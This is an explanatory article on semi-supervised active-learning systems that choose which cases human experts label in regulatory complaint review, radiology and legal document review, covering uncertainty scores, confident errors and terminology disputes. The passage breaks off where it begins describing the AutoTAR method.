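# Semi-supervised models that choose which cases human experts label in high-stakes decisions

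## Who chooses the cases and who decides

A semi-supervised model learns from a small number of cases that people have labeled and a much larger number that they haven't. Such models suit hospitals, law firms and government offices, which have many files but little expert time. Many developers also let the model choose which cases an expert reviews next. Supporters often call this "AI-in-the-loop" because, in their view, the expert still makes the decision and the model only directs the expert's attention. Other writers use the phrase to mean nearly the opposite.

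### One loop, step by step

Suppose a medical regulator holds 10,000 complaint files and wants to know which of them describe a serious injury. Its experts read 200 files and label each one "serious" or "not serious". A model then trains on all 10,000 files, the 200 with labels and the 9,800 without. It picks 50 more files for the experts to label, trains again with the new labels, and picks another 50. After ten rounds, the experts have labelled 700 files, or 7% of the total, and have not opened the other 9,300.

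A model can learn mostly resemblance from unlabelled files, such as which words occur together and which files form groups. A "serious" label on one file is therefore also evidence about the files most similar to it. Training on labelled and unlabelled files together is called semi-supervised learning. One common method uses pseudo-labels, which are the model's own high-confidence answers, treated as true labels in further training. This supplies thousands of extra training examples without any work from the experts, but a wrong pseudo-label makes the next version of the model more likely to repeat the mistake on similar files.

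Picking the next 50 files is a different mechanism, called active learning, in which the model chooses which cases human experts label. It does this with a selection rule, which is a formula or threshold. (The next section, on medical images, covers the formulas.) A common kind of rule sends experts the files on which the model is least certain, whereas pseudo-labels go to the files on which it is most certain.

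Both mechanisms depend on calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that reports 95% confidence on each of 6,000 complaint files gets about 300 of them wrong, while a model that reports the same confidence but is right only 85% of the time gets about 900 wrong. A rule that sends experts only uncertain files will miss all of these confident errors. To find them, the regulator needs a random audit, in which experts also review files drawn by chance, including ones the model is sure about. An expert who read 100 of the 6,000 files at random would expect to find about five errors from the well-calibrated model and about fifteen from the other.

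### Human-in-the-loop against AI-in-the-loop

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), a short position paper from the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, sets out the usual distinction between the two terms. Natarajan and colleagues complain that researchers call many systems "human-in-the-loop" when a human actually runs them. They report no experiment and base their case on examples and on three differences between the two kinds of system, in control, source of bias and evaluation.

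In a human-in-the-loop system, the model drives the decision and people supply labels, corrections or approval. For example, people can correct a video recommender's bad recommendation, and the software takes the correction into account, but it still decides what to show. In an AI-in-the-loop system, the human makes the decision and the model supports it. For example, when a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with an injured knee, the software suggests a second look because of the diabetes. The physician may change the prescription or may decide that relieving acute pain matters more. Natarajan and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of system apart by imagining the AI removed, in which case the physician would still be treating patients.

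Their account of bias is less tidy. They attribute bias in human-in-the-loop systems to the experts' prejudices and to the data, and warn that an adversary could feed the model false advice. In AI-in-the-loop systems they blame mainly the model and its data, but later add that these systems are also exposed to the way people interpret the output. A fair reading is that bias enters a human-in-the-loop system through what people put into the model, and an AI-in-the-loop system through what the model shows people and how they interpret it. Bias can enter the regulator's system in both ways, because the experts' labels shape the model and the model's picks affect which complaints the experts see.

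The distinction is most useful in practice for evaluation. Developers usually score human-in-the-loop systems on the model's own accuracy, precision (the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly) and recall (the share of relevant cases that it flags). Natarajan and colleagues want AI-in-the-loop systems judged by their effect on the person and on the aim of the whole process, such as patients' health. They consider ablation studies, which remove one component and measure what changes, useful for human-in-the-loop systems and essential for AI-in-the-loop ones. They also want designers to ask first whether a task that people already perform needs AI at all. If experts actually make the decision, a paper that reports only the model's accuracy omits most of what matters.

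The AI-in-the-loop name is difficult to apply to the regulator's loop, though, because Natarajan and colleagues class active learning as human-in-the-loop. They reason that the system controls the learning by selecting which cases people see, and they criticise the method for assuming that people like being efficient labelling machines. Their table of examples sorts tasks into "automate" (human-in-the-loop) and "collaborate" (AI-in-the-loop). The "automate" tasks include grading assignments, where software comments on common mistakes while the instructor sets the grading scheme and reviews uncertain cases, and fraud detection, where software flags transactions and people confirm them. A physician who picks and adapts one of several AI-generated treatment plans counts as "collaborate". By this classification, a model that sends its uncertain cases to an expert is automation with human help,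 however much authority the expert has over those cases.

The same paper then weakens its own distinction by describing the two kinds of problem as nested. A narrow, well-understood task such as spotting drug interactions suits human-in-the-loop, while the general diagnosis around it suits AI-in-the-loop. The regulator's loop has the same structure. The model largely runs the narrow task of sorting complaints, which is part of the officials' wider decision about whether to open an inquiry. A vendor could therefore call the same system human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop, depending on how much of the process it chose to describe.

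### Rival uses of the phrase

The idea is older than the 2025 paper. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, described "algorithm-in-the-loop" systems, which use computation to make up for people's blind spots. They had in mind pretrial risk assessments, which are statistical scores of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The judge considers the score but makes the decision. Green and Chen distinguish these systems from human-in-the-loop systems, in which people make up for the algorithm's blind spots. They too give active learning as an example of human-in-the-loop.

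Later the same year Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, proposed three principles for judging such systems:

- **Accuracy.** People who use the algorithm should predict more accurately than they would without it.
- **Reliability.** People should be able to judge how well they and the algorithm are doing, and should lean on the algorithm accordingly.
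- **Fairness.** People should respond to the algorithm in ways that do not depend on race, gender or other sensitive attributes.

They tested the principles on workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the pretrial setting, 1,156 people estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of release. In the loan setting, 732 people estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases under one of six conditions, which varied whether and how the model's prediction appeared. Nearly every way of showing the prediction improved accuracy, but none met the other two principles. In no condition could participants tell how accurate they or the model were, and in some the people who rated the model more highly had seen it perform worse. The loan data did not record race, but in the pretrial setting participants leaned towards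 higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white ones.

The participants were laypeople, and judges or loan officers may do better. The reliability result is still relevant to any system that relies on a human check, because giving a person the final decision helps only if they can recognise a wrong answer.

*Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022), a survey of systems that combine people and software, keeps the term "algorithm-in-the-loop" for systems that aid human decisions and adds a "hybrid" category for two-way collaboration. System builders have tended to prefer "AI-in-the-loop", though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

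Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *KnowledgeShovel*, use the term "AI-in-the-loop" for a tool that helps geoscientists extract data from published papers. The software proposes tables, figures and values in several stages, and the researcher corrects each stage before errors accumulate. They chose this design because they thought the human-in-the-loop approach had failed their users. Training an accurate model took about as many hand-labelled papers as the researchers needed to process, so the labelling saved no work. Their tool instead relies on general models and drops the repeated labelling for training, so it has very little in common with the regulator's loop. They report that, in a user study of seven researchers, the tool made the work efficient with satisfactory accuracy.

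British planning offices must publish application documents while protecting the personal information in them. Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, describe software that lists possible names, addresses and signatures for an officer to confirm, and redacts nothing without the officer's approval. The software uses active learning to send uncertain cases for additional human review, but it does not learn to approve its own suggestions. Malmqvist and Barber call this AI-in-the-loop because an officer confirms everything. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems that act alone and escalate only exceptions or low-confidence cases. Their AI-in-the-loop system therefore includes active learning, which Natarajan and colleagues treat as a mark of human-in-the-loop systems.

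Their figures come from a controlled proof of concept on 440 documents. The live pilot, which began at four local authorities in autumn 2025, had not yet produced any. In the proof of concept, median handling time fell from 65 to 35 seconds per document, and users accepted 92% of suggestions. That acceptance rate could reflect either a good model or users who had stopped checking. Recall was 97% for names and 92% for signatures, so about eight signatures in a hundred never reached the list. An officer who confirms every item on the list makes no decision about those eight unless they happen to notice them on the page.

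In *AI-in-the-Loop*, Schöning and Westerkamp (2023) propose the opposite for software embedded in devices and control systems, putting the AI where the user used to be. The AI does most of the work and asks the user when it is unsure or detects a safety-critical situation. They see this as a step towards full automation. Their "AI-in-the-loop" is almost exactly what Malmqvist and Barber call "human-in-the-loop". The concept is a proposal, and the paper's only user test, with 16 students, was of a separate tool for designing neural networks.

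### Three questions in place of one name

Since the names conflict, it is safer to describe an arrangement by its answers to three questions.

The model or the expert may choose the cases, or they may be selected at random or by a fixed rule, such as selecting every case. In the regulator's loop, the experts choose the first 200 files and the model chooses the rest.

Descriptions of these systems often don't say who decides the cases that aren't sent to experts. The regulator could let the model's label stand on the remaining 9,300 files, so the model would decide 93% of complaints. It could have staff read all of them eventually, with the model setting only the order. It could also close every file that nobody flagged, which would decide those complaints by default. The experts' work looks the same to them in all three versions. Assigning each case to either the model or a human for a decision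 is called routing. A rule for selecting cases becomes a routing rule as soon as the model's answer stands on the cases the experts don't see.

Having the last word means having the authority to overrule. An official may have this authority over all 10,000 complaints but in practice use it only on the files that reach them. Whether that would satisfy a legal duty of human oversight is discussed in the Amsterdam welfare case below.

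| Arrangement | Who picks the cases | Who decides the cases not sent | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's complaint loop | The model, after the first 200 | The model, later readers or a default, as the regulator chooses | Officials, on the files they open |
| Grading example in Natarajan and colleagues | The model, by flagging uncertain work | The model, under the instructor's scheme | The instructor, on the work reviewed |
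| KnowledgeShovel | Researchers, who choose the papers | No extracted result is meant to skip the researcher | The researcher |
| Planning system in Malmqvist and Barber | Every document goes to an officer; the model puts uncertain ones forward for extra review | Nobody, for personal details the model fails to list | The planning officer |
| Proposal in Schöning and Westerkamp | The model | The model | The user, when the model asks |

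Using one name for these systems hides differences in who chooses the cases and who decides. The planning officer makes the final decision on every suggestion but depends on the model to find the items. The instructor sets the grading policy but never sees the assignments that the software grades wrongly with high confidence. A study can show whether such arrangements make judgements more reliable only by comparing them with an alternative.

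### Four arrangements to compare

A study of the regulator's problem could compare four arrangements: experts alone, the model alone, experts reviewing every model output, and experts judging only the cases the model selects while the model decides the rest.

Some invented figures show how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose experts working unaided judge 95% of the 10,000 files correctly and the model judges 90% correctly. The 1,000 files with the model's lowest confidence scores contain 400 of its 1,000 errors. Assume that experts still judge 95% of these files correctly, which is generous because the files are probably hard for people too. Assume also that reviewers who see the model's answer on every file correct some of its errors and never change a correct answer to a wrong one.

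| Arrangement | Files an expert reads | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 10,000 | 500 |
| Model alone | 0 | 1,000 |
| Experts review every output and correct 70% of the model's errors | 10,000 | 300 |
| Experts review every output and correct 30% of the model's errors | 10,000 | 700 |
| Experts judge the 1,000 least certain files | 1,000 | 650 |
| Experts judge 1,000 files drawn at random | 1,000 | about 950 |

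Giving the experts the files the model selects easily beats using the model alone here, with 650 errors instead of 1,000, but so does giving them a random tenth of the files. Beating the model alone therefore shows that the experts have information the model lacks, but is only weak evidence that the model chose the right files for them.

A win over experts alone is just as ambiguous. If the model were right on 97% of files, it would make 300 errors on its own, compared with the experts' 500. Any arrangement that mostly followed such a model would beat unaided experts, and researchers who made only that comparison would credit the loop with the model's accuracy. In the table as it stands, selection leaves 150 more errors than experts alone, but the experts read only a tenth as many files, which a regulator short of staff might gladly accept.

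The relevant comparison is with experts reviewing every output, because both approaches use the same experts and the same model and differ only in whether the model decides which files the experts see. Full review is also what a cautious organisation would probably do by default after buying the software. The result depends on what share of the model's errors its selection rule catches and on how often reviewers accept the model's answer when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance. The share caught depends on how informative the model's confidence is. In the table, selection does worse than full review by attentive reviewers and better than full review by inattentive ones. A fair study also has to count expert hours, because matching the results of full review with a tenth of the reading is a considerable improvement.

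In the 2019 pretrial experiment, which used real data, Green and Chen had 554 people each predict outcomes for 25 defendants, with or without the model's prediction. They scored each forecast as one minus the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.75. People alone averaged 0.756, people shown the model on every case 0.786, and the model alone 0.807. The false alarm rates were 17.7%, 14.8% and 10.1%, respectively. Showing people the model was therefore a success compared with people alone but a failure compared with the model alone. Green and Chen found no sign of complementarity, where a human and a model together are more accurate than either alone. They did not test having people judge only selected defendants, so the experiment does not show whether selection would have closed the gap.

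Full review can also be designed in different ways, and the design can affect its score. In Green and Chen's later pretrial experiment, people who saw the model's prediction from the start scored 0.774, while people who made their own estimate first, then saw the prediction and could revise, scored 0.782. The order was the same in the loan setting, with scores of 0.802 and 0.813. A study can therefore make its selection rule look better by comparing it with a poorly designed review. These participants also had little to add to the model's predictions. About 32% of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of release, so someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.78 (a calculation from the published rates), slightly above the people who saw the prediction from the start. Radiologists and lawyers presumably add more in their own fields, which is a reason to test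 selection on them directly.

A further problem with all four arrangements is that studies may judge them by the wrong measure. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) point out that many public decisions weigh risk against other goals, so more accurate predictions need not produce better decisions. If a score makes officials give more weight to risk at the expense of those other goals, a study that counts only predictive errors will record the change as an improvement.

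The other problem is that the correct answers are missing for some cases. The 2019 experiment could score its predictions only because it included only defendants whom courts had released; nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. A model that selects cases for experts to label creates the same gap by design. The regulator can count errors on the 700 files that its experts labelled, but it has no labels to check the other 9,300 against. To measure the model's errors on those files, experts would need to label at least a random sample of them.

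## Choosing which medical images radiologists label

Hospitals store far more scans than radiologists have time to label, so developers of medical imaging software have good reason to combine semi-supervised learning with active learning, as in the complaint example. The radiologists' labels are training data, so they affect patients only once a hospital uses the trained model.

### Entropy, the simplest selection rule

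Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Huang, Yang and Fu (2026), in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning*, list it among the common ways to estimate how much a model would gain from an expert's label. For a scan that is either benign or malignant, the formula is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the model's probability for "benign" and the result is in bits. Entropy is 1 bit when the model is split evenly and 0 when it is certain.

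Suppose the model gives one scan a probability just over 95% of being benign and another 55%. The entropy of the 95% scan is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322, or about 0.29 bits. The entropy of the 55% scan is 0.55 × 0.862 + 0.45 × 1.152, or about 0.99 bits. If the radiologist has time for only one, the rule selects the 55% scan regardless of what the scans actually show, because the formula uses only the model's probability.

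### From evidence to an uncertainty score

In *Consistency-based Semi-supervised Evidential Active Learning Framework for Robust Classification of Radiology Images*, Balaram, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built CSEAL, a more elaborate loop for X-ray, CT and MRI images. They argue that a single probability can be a poor guide to how uncertain a model is. A figure of 55% might reflect plenty of conflicting evidence or hardly any evidence.

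For each possible abnormality, their networks therefore produce a number α for the evidence that it is present and a number β for the evidence that it is absent. Both are always greater than 1. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. The curve is nearly flat when α and β are close to 1 and narrow when they are large. The model's prediction is the mean of this distribution, α/(α + β).

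The best-performing version trains two networks side by side and gives each a differently altered copy of the same image. Training reduces a weighted sum of three losses. On labelled images, the prediction loss, which is the standard cross-entropy loss averaged over the Beta distribution, penalises a network for giving a low probability to the radiologist's label. A regularisation loss on the same images penalises evidence for the wrong answer, so if the radiologist labelled a haemorrhage, training pushes β back towards 1. The consistency loss is the average squared difference between the two networks' probabilities, so it needs no label. It trains the networks to give the same answer for both copies of a scan, and unlabelled scans affect this version's training only through this loss.

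After training, the framework gives every unlabelled image an uncertainty score:

PU = 1 − (α − 1)/(α + β) − (β − 1)/(α + β)

This simplifies to 2/(α + β). With almost no evidence, α and β are both close to 1, and so is the score. The score depends only on the total amount of evidence, although Balaram and colleagues describe it as implicitly covering both ambiguous images and gaps in the model's knowledge. An image with α = 1.8 and β = 2.2 scores 0.5, while one with α = 18 and β = 22 scores 0.05. Entropy would rank the two images equally, because the model gives both a 55% chance of being normal.

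If an image can show several abnormalities, the framework averages their scores. For a CT or MRI scan, which consists of many slices, it takes the 95th percentile of the slice scores so that one odd slice does not dominate. The annotator labels the scans with the highest scores, and the framework adds them to the training set and retrains the networks from their initial weights. The loop stops when the labelling budget runs out, which is practical but does not show how many errors remain.

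### What selection added to random choice

Balaram and colleagues used four public datasets: 112,120 chest X-rays with 14 possible abnormalities, 17,079 head CT scans with five types of bleeding, 1,370 knee MRI exams, and 26,684 chest X-rays with some deliberately corrupted labels. All the labels existed before the experiments, so radiologists did not label any scans in response to the model's selections. Software produced the labels for the larger X-ray collection from radiologists' written reports. The researchers also ensured that the first random batch included every abnormality, which a hospital could not guarantee without labels.

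The main measure is AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. With less than 10% of the labels (fewer than 4,360 chest X-rays or 125 knee scans), the best version reached 90% of the AUROC of a model trained on all the labels. This target is easier than it sounds, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 50%. With a mid-range number of labels, the same version also beat three earlier methods that combine image selection with unlabelled data, by 2.4 to 19.7 points depending on the method and dataset.

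The comparison with random choice is more informative, and Balaram and colleagues report it for slices of the head CT scans. Each cell in the table gives AUROC and then AUPRC, as percentages averaged over three runs. AUPRC summarises precision at every level of recall and is a stricter test than AUROC when abnormalities are rare.

| Labelled scans | Random choice, plus unlabelled scans | Selected scans only | Selected scans, plus unlabelled scans |
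|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 82.4 / 24.2 | 82.5 / 30.7 | 86.2 / 35.9 |
| 136 | 85.5 / 30.8 | 85.2 / 36.3 | 87.0 / 42.2 |
| 205 | 87.6 / 35.8 | 87.2 / 40.9 | 88.8 / 47.0 |

Selection added more than 11 points of AUPRC at every budget, about twice as much as the unlabelled scans added. The gain in AUROC shrank from 3.8 points at 68 scans to 1.2 points at 205, about the size of the variation between runs. Balaram and colleagues explain that the model tends to be less certain about abnormal slices because they are rarer, so the rule selects more of them for labelling. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training the networks on more examples of bleeding. The budgets are also larger than the scan counts suggest, because a scan in this collection has about 34 slices, each with its own label. The 68 scans therefore represent roughly 2,300 labelled slices (a calculation from the dataset's totals).

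The general approach predates this paper. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023) describes a 2022 version that Balaram and colleagues applied to chest X-rays. Outside medicine, *Deep Active Learning* (2024) reports that selecting which images to label, combined with consistency training, worked considerably better than choosing them at random on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

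When Balaram and colleagues corrupted X-ray labels, all three selection rules they tried did worse than random choice once 31.4% of the labels were wrong. They suggest that the rules were choosing up to 10.9% more mislabelled images. This is plausible because the researchers had corrupted the labels of unclear cases, which are the ones an uncertainty rule selects. Real annotators probably also make more mistakes on unclear cases.

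The most realistic test of CSEAL used 296 brain MRI studies from clinical practice. Neuroradiology fellows and radiography students had already marked the abnormal areas, and an annotation platform loaded their labels in batches to simulate live labelling. With 40 to 70 labelled studies, conventional active learning scored 4.5 to 11 AUPRC points below random selection. CSEAL came close to the fully trained model's performance after 40 studies. However, it differed from the random workflow in both its training method and its selection rule, so this test does not show how much the selection rule contributed.

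The platform also labels the remaining studies automatically. CSEAL's automatic labels matched the fellows' labels 3.3 to 13.9 points more often than the other two workflows' labels did. Balaram and colleagues expect reviewers to correct the errors, but if a hospital skips that review, the model's label is final for every study that no expert has labelled. All of these results concern the model's accuracy, and the study did not test whether radiologists diagnose better with the trained model.

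### A missed tumour that no radiologist sees

A model may rate a scan just over 95% "benign" when the scan actually shows a tumour. The prediction's entropy is 0.29 bits, which puts the scan far down the labelling queue, so the radiologist labels other scans.

If the loop also uses pseudo-labels, the model can train on its own confident mistakes. *Towards Professional Level Crowd Annotation of Expert Domain Data* (Wang and Vasconcelos) gives 0.95 as the confidence threshold in FixMatch, a pseudo-labelling method for images. The model's confidence that the missed tumour is benign exceeds that threshold, so the scan enters the training set labelled "benign". The next version of the model learns from this false label and might rate this scan, and others like it, 97% "benign". Their entropy would then fall to 0.19 bits, and an expert would be even less likely to see them.

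Balaram and colleagues criticise an earlier method, Cost-Effective Active Learning, for reinforcing its own mistakes in this way. It combined high-confidence pseudo-labels with uncertainty-based selection. CSEAL has no 0.95 threshold, and its networks restart from their original weights, so errors do not carry directly into the next round. But one of CSEAL's four variants trains on pseudo-labels for unlabelled images. In the best-performing version, both networks can classify the tumour as benign, and the consistency loss is then too small to correct them.

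The evidence score does not help with this scan either. If the prediction is 95% "benign", the evidence for "malignant" makes up 5% of the total. That evidence must be greater than 1, so the total must be greater than 20 and the score below 0.1. A scan with a 55% prediction can score almost 0.9. CSEAL can therefore distinguish kinds of uncertain scan, but it always gives a confident mistake a low score.

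Its extension for unreliable labels could make matters worse, because it ignores labelled images with a high loss, assuming that a low loss indicates a correct label. But a radiologist's correct label also produces a high loss when it contradicts a confident prediction. Even if the missed tumour reached a radiologist by chance, the extension might ignore the correction. Balaram and colleagues do not report a test of this.

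Wang and Vasconcelos provide some evidence that pseudo-labels can make models less accurate in specialist subjects. On photographs of 100 bird species, a model trained only on expert labels was right 58.7% of the time, while FixMatch, which also trains on pseudo-labels, was right 53.2% of the time. On 200 species of fungi, FixMatch helped, raising accuracy from 53.8% to 56.3%. They attribute the failures of such methods to classes that differ only in small details and to poorly calibrated confidence. The effect seems to depend on the data, so a hospital would have to measure it on its own scans.

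### Uncertainty is not the same as error

de Carvalho, de Carvalho Júnior and colleagues (2026), in *iSAGE*, argue that this weakness affects every rule that relies on the model's output probabilities. Two predictions with identical probabilities receive identical scores even if one is right and the other wrong. Such a rule can find uncertainty but cannot tell a confident error from a confident correct answer. Someone looking at the image may be able to tell them apart immediately.

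Their evidence comes from remote sensing, where a model labels every pixel of an aerial photograph as, for example, road, building or car. A person looks at the model's output laid over the photograph and clicks on pixels where the model is confidently wrong. The model trains on those clicks, and the person then looks for the remaining errors. In the experiments, the person could click on at most one pixel per class in each image per round.

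On a public benchmark of the German town of Vaihingen, this method scored 76.78% on a measure of overlap between predicted and true areas, compared with 76.65% for a model trained on every pixel. De Carvalho and colleagues ran four automatic alternatives through the same loop: entropy selection, random selection, pseudo-labels, and a method that spreads labels to similar nearby pixels. All four levelled off 7.4 to 14.5 points lower. Entropy selection received correct stored labels for every pixel it chose, and even 100 times as many labels per class did not close the gap.

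On a second dataset, from Brasília, the advantage over random selection was largest for small objects. Models trained to find only cars scored 74.05% with human-chosen pixels and 39.74% with random ones. For large areas of open ground, the figures were 88.13% and 85.05%. The result for cars may not apply to small tumours, because radiologists sometimes miss tumours themselves, while almost anyone can see that a model has missed a car.

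The person in this loop also has to look through the images to find the errors. De Carvalho and colleagues limit the number of clicks, which is reasonable when clicking takes the most effort. In radiology, reading the scan takes the most effort, so a radiologist who checked every scan for errors the model made confidently would already have done most of the work that selection is supposed to save.

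The experiment is still a useful test of letting people choose cases through a visual interface. A real person made the choices, although a single annotator marked the entire Brasília dataset. A hospital could try a version that needs fewer resources, in which radiologists look through the scans in one group and pick a few to label. The hospital would need to count the radiologists' viewing time as well as their labels.

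### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

One possible response to de Carvalho and colleagues is to measure uncertainty better. Some scans are hard to read however much the model learns (aleatoric uncertainty), while others are hard only because the model has seen few like them (epistemic uncertainty). More labels should reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so selecting scans by that alone might work better.

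*BALD-SAM* (2026) describes a standard way to choose which images to label, called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. For each image, the method takes the entropy of several plausible models' average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions. The difference is the uncertainty due to disagreement between the models. The table shows the calculation for three invented scans and two models.

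| Scan | Models' probabilities for "malignant" | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred shadow | 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar condition | 5% and 95% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Missed tumour | 5% and 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Entropy gives the blurred shadow and the unfamiliar condition the same priority. The disagreement rule picks only the unfamiliar condition, which is an improvement if radiologists can't interpret the shadow either. But it gives the missed tumour a score of zero, because both models make the same mistake.

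Results are mixed even for ordinary cases. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used image data for which the exact amount of each kind of uncertainty was known, and reports that selecting cases by the model's ignorance raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as selecting by entropy. In practice, developers have to estimate the model's ignorance. In the experiments in *probly* (2026), which used estimates, rules based on total uncertainty consistently beat rules based on ignorance alone, although the difference was less clear on CIFAR-10. One suggested reason is that ambiguous cases lie near the boundary between classes, where labels are useful. Neither comparison used live experts.

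Disagreement between experts provides information that the model's output lacks. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, train a set of networks on final labels, then fine-tune a copy of the set on the experts' votes. For example, if two out of six experts say "yes", the copy is trained to predict about 33%. Variation among the original networks' predictions measures uncertainty from gaps in what the model has learned. Ambiguity is measured with the copy, as the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "yes". This value is highest when p is 50%.

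This could reveal some confident errors. Suppose the original networks all give the missed tumour a 5% chance of being malignant, but experts often disagree about similar scans, so the copy gives it 40%. Its ambiguity then rises from about 0.05 to 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. The method helps less if experts readily recognise such tumours and only the model gets them wrong, because the experts' votes would show no disagreement.

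Khalin and colleagues tested how well the scores rank a model's errors. They set aside the most uncertain cases, measured performance on the rest, and compared the result with that of a perfect ranking, which removes the errors first. Adding expert votes closed 49% of the remaining gap to the perfect ranking on images of blood-typing tests, but only 7% on outlines of lung nodules in CT scans, the task closest to the tumour example. A simpler version with one set of networks cut the error rate on the blood images from 3.43% to 0.41% by setting aside 20% of them.

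On the blood images, the six experts' combined votes were only marginally better than the most accurate expert's votes alone, and the best three experts' combined votes were better than either. A hospital may therefore gain more from a few accurate readers than from a large panel.

The datasets already included the votes, which came from real experts, but no expert reviewed the cases that the method set aside. Khalin and colleagues simulated this review by assuming that an expert would judge about 95.6% of these cases with certainty and perfect accuracy, and could repeat the test for the rest. They did not use the scores to choose new training labels, and they left active learning and prospective clinical studies to future work.

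### Cases where the expert is sure

If uncertainty rules tend to select cases that people also find difficult, developers could look for cases that are difficult only for the model. Chung, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies*, with security analysts at a large financial company. The analysts looked for emails that might be leaking company data. For privacy reasons they could not read the messages or attachments, so they had to judge from details such as subject lines, file names and sizes.

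In an initial study, ten analysts each labelled 20 emails a day for eight rounds and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Among those who trained a model alone, confidence had a correlation of 0.44 with the model's improvement in the next round. Models trained by a group did no better than those trained by one person. The analysts in the group agreed with each other less as the study went on.

Chung and colleagues then ranked emails by the model's uncertainty minus the analyst's. They report that this improved the model more than existing selection methods did. They recommend the rule for the early rounds if the analysts' confidence is well calibrated. Less skilled analysts were overconfident, so the rule would tend to select emails they were likely to mislabel.

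The email analysts were experts doing their normal work, which makes the email study more realistic than the radiology experiments. But the rule does not select emails on which both the analyst and the model are confident. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that labelling such cases would be useful when the model is wrong, but they expect the overall gain to be small and leave the question to later research. A tumour that the model confidently misses but a radiologist would recognise at once falls into this group. The average gain in accuracy may be small, but a single missed cancer can be very serious for the patient.

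### People who check or hunt for confident errors

Wang and Vasconcelos have crowd workers with no specialist knowledge check pseudo-labels before the model trains on them. A worker sees a photograph, several examples of the species that the model suggests, and several examples of similar species. The worker then agrees with the suggestion, disagrees or answers "I don't know". If the model mistakes a red-bellied woodpecker for a red-headed one, the worker can compare the heads without knowing either name. The software also highlights the parts of the photograph that best distinguish the species.

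Only pseudo-labels that a worker accepts enter the training set. Accuracy on the 100 bird species rose to 68.6%, compared with 58.7% for expert labels alone and 61.3% for the best fully automatic method. On the fungi it reached 60.0%, compared with 53.8% and 56.9%. With human checks, the best confidence threshold on the birds was 0.25, compared with FixMatch's 0.95, because workers could reject many of the extra errors that a lower threshold lets through.

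When Wang and Vasconcelos instead sent workers the photographs with the highest entropy, the model was worse than with random selection because non-experts made too many mistakes on the hardest photographs. Something similar happened with the corrupted X-ray labels. Active learning usually assumes that people label cases correctly, but they are most likely to make mistakes on the cases it selects.

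If this arrangement were used in radiology, the missed tumour would be shown to a person because its pseudo-label was confident. But that person would have to be a radiologist, and checking thousands of confident pseudo-labels would take up most of the time that semi-supervised learning saves. Wang and Vasconcelos estimate that their method can match $1,700 of supervised training for $800. Their estimate comes from a simulation in which an expert label costs $1 and a worker's check costs one cent, a difference that disappears if only radiologists can do the checking. Showing people the model's answer can also influence theirs, as a later section discusses.

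Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost go further in *Beat the Machine* and pay people to look for cases that a model gets wrong with high confidence, which are the cases that entropy ranks last. The people they paid were not radiologists, and the approach would be harder to apply to scans because someone has to establish that the model was wrong before paying the reward. For a suspected tumour, that may require a biopsy or a later scan.

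Labelling randomly chosen images can also reveal a model's confident errors, and CSEAL already requires some of these labels. Besides the images it selects, it needs labels for a small validation set that grows by random selection as the labelling budget increases. Balaram and colleagues use this set to choose the best version of the model. A hospital could also use it to audit the model by counting how often a radiologist's label contradicts a confident prediction, although a set this small would contain few missed tumours.

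## Legal document review and how to measure what the model leaves out

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to search its files and hand over the documents relevant to a request. The files may include a million emails, and often fewer than one in fifty is relevant. Reading them all is very expensive, so many law firms use technology-assisted review, in which software selects documents for lawyers to read and learns from their decisions. Under the federal rules, a lawyer must certify that the response is based on a reasonable inquiry, and courts limit searches that would cost more than they are worth.

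In the radiology experiments, experts' labels were used only to train a model, but in a lawsuit they largely determine which documents the other side receives. A document that a reviewer marks "relevant" is usually handed over unless it is legally privileged. A document that nobody reads is usually not handed over, so it is treated as "not relevant" by default.

### Recall, and why lawyers misjudge it

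Recall is the number of relevant documents found divided by the number that exist. Lawyers can work out precision from the documents they have found, but recall also depends on documents that nobody has read.

Reviewers' impressions are a poor substitute for measuring how many relevant documents a search missed. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, describe a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which skilled paralegals ran keyword searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so they had little reason to suspect a problem.

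### Continuous active learning, step by step

Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, have done much of the research on a method called continuous active learning. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a version called AutoTAR, which works as follows:

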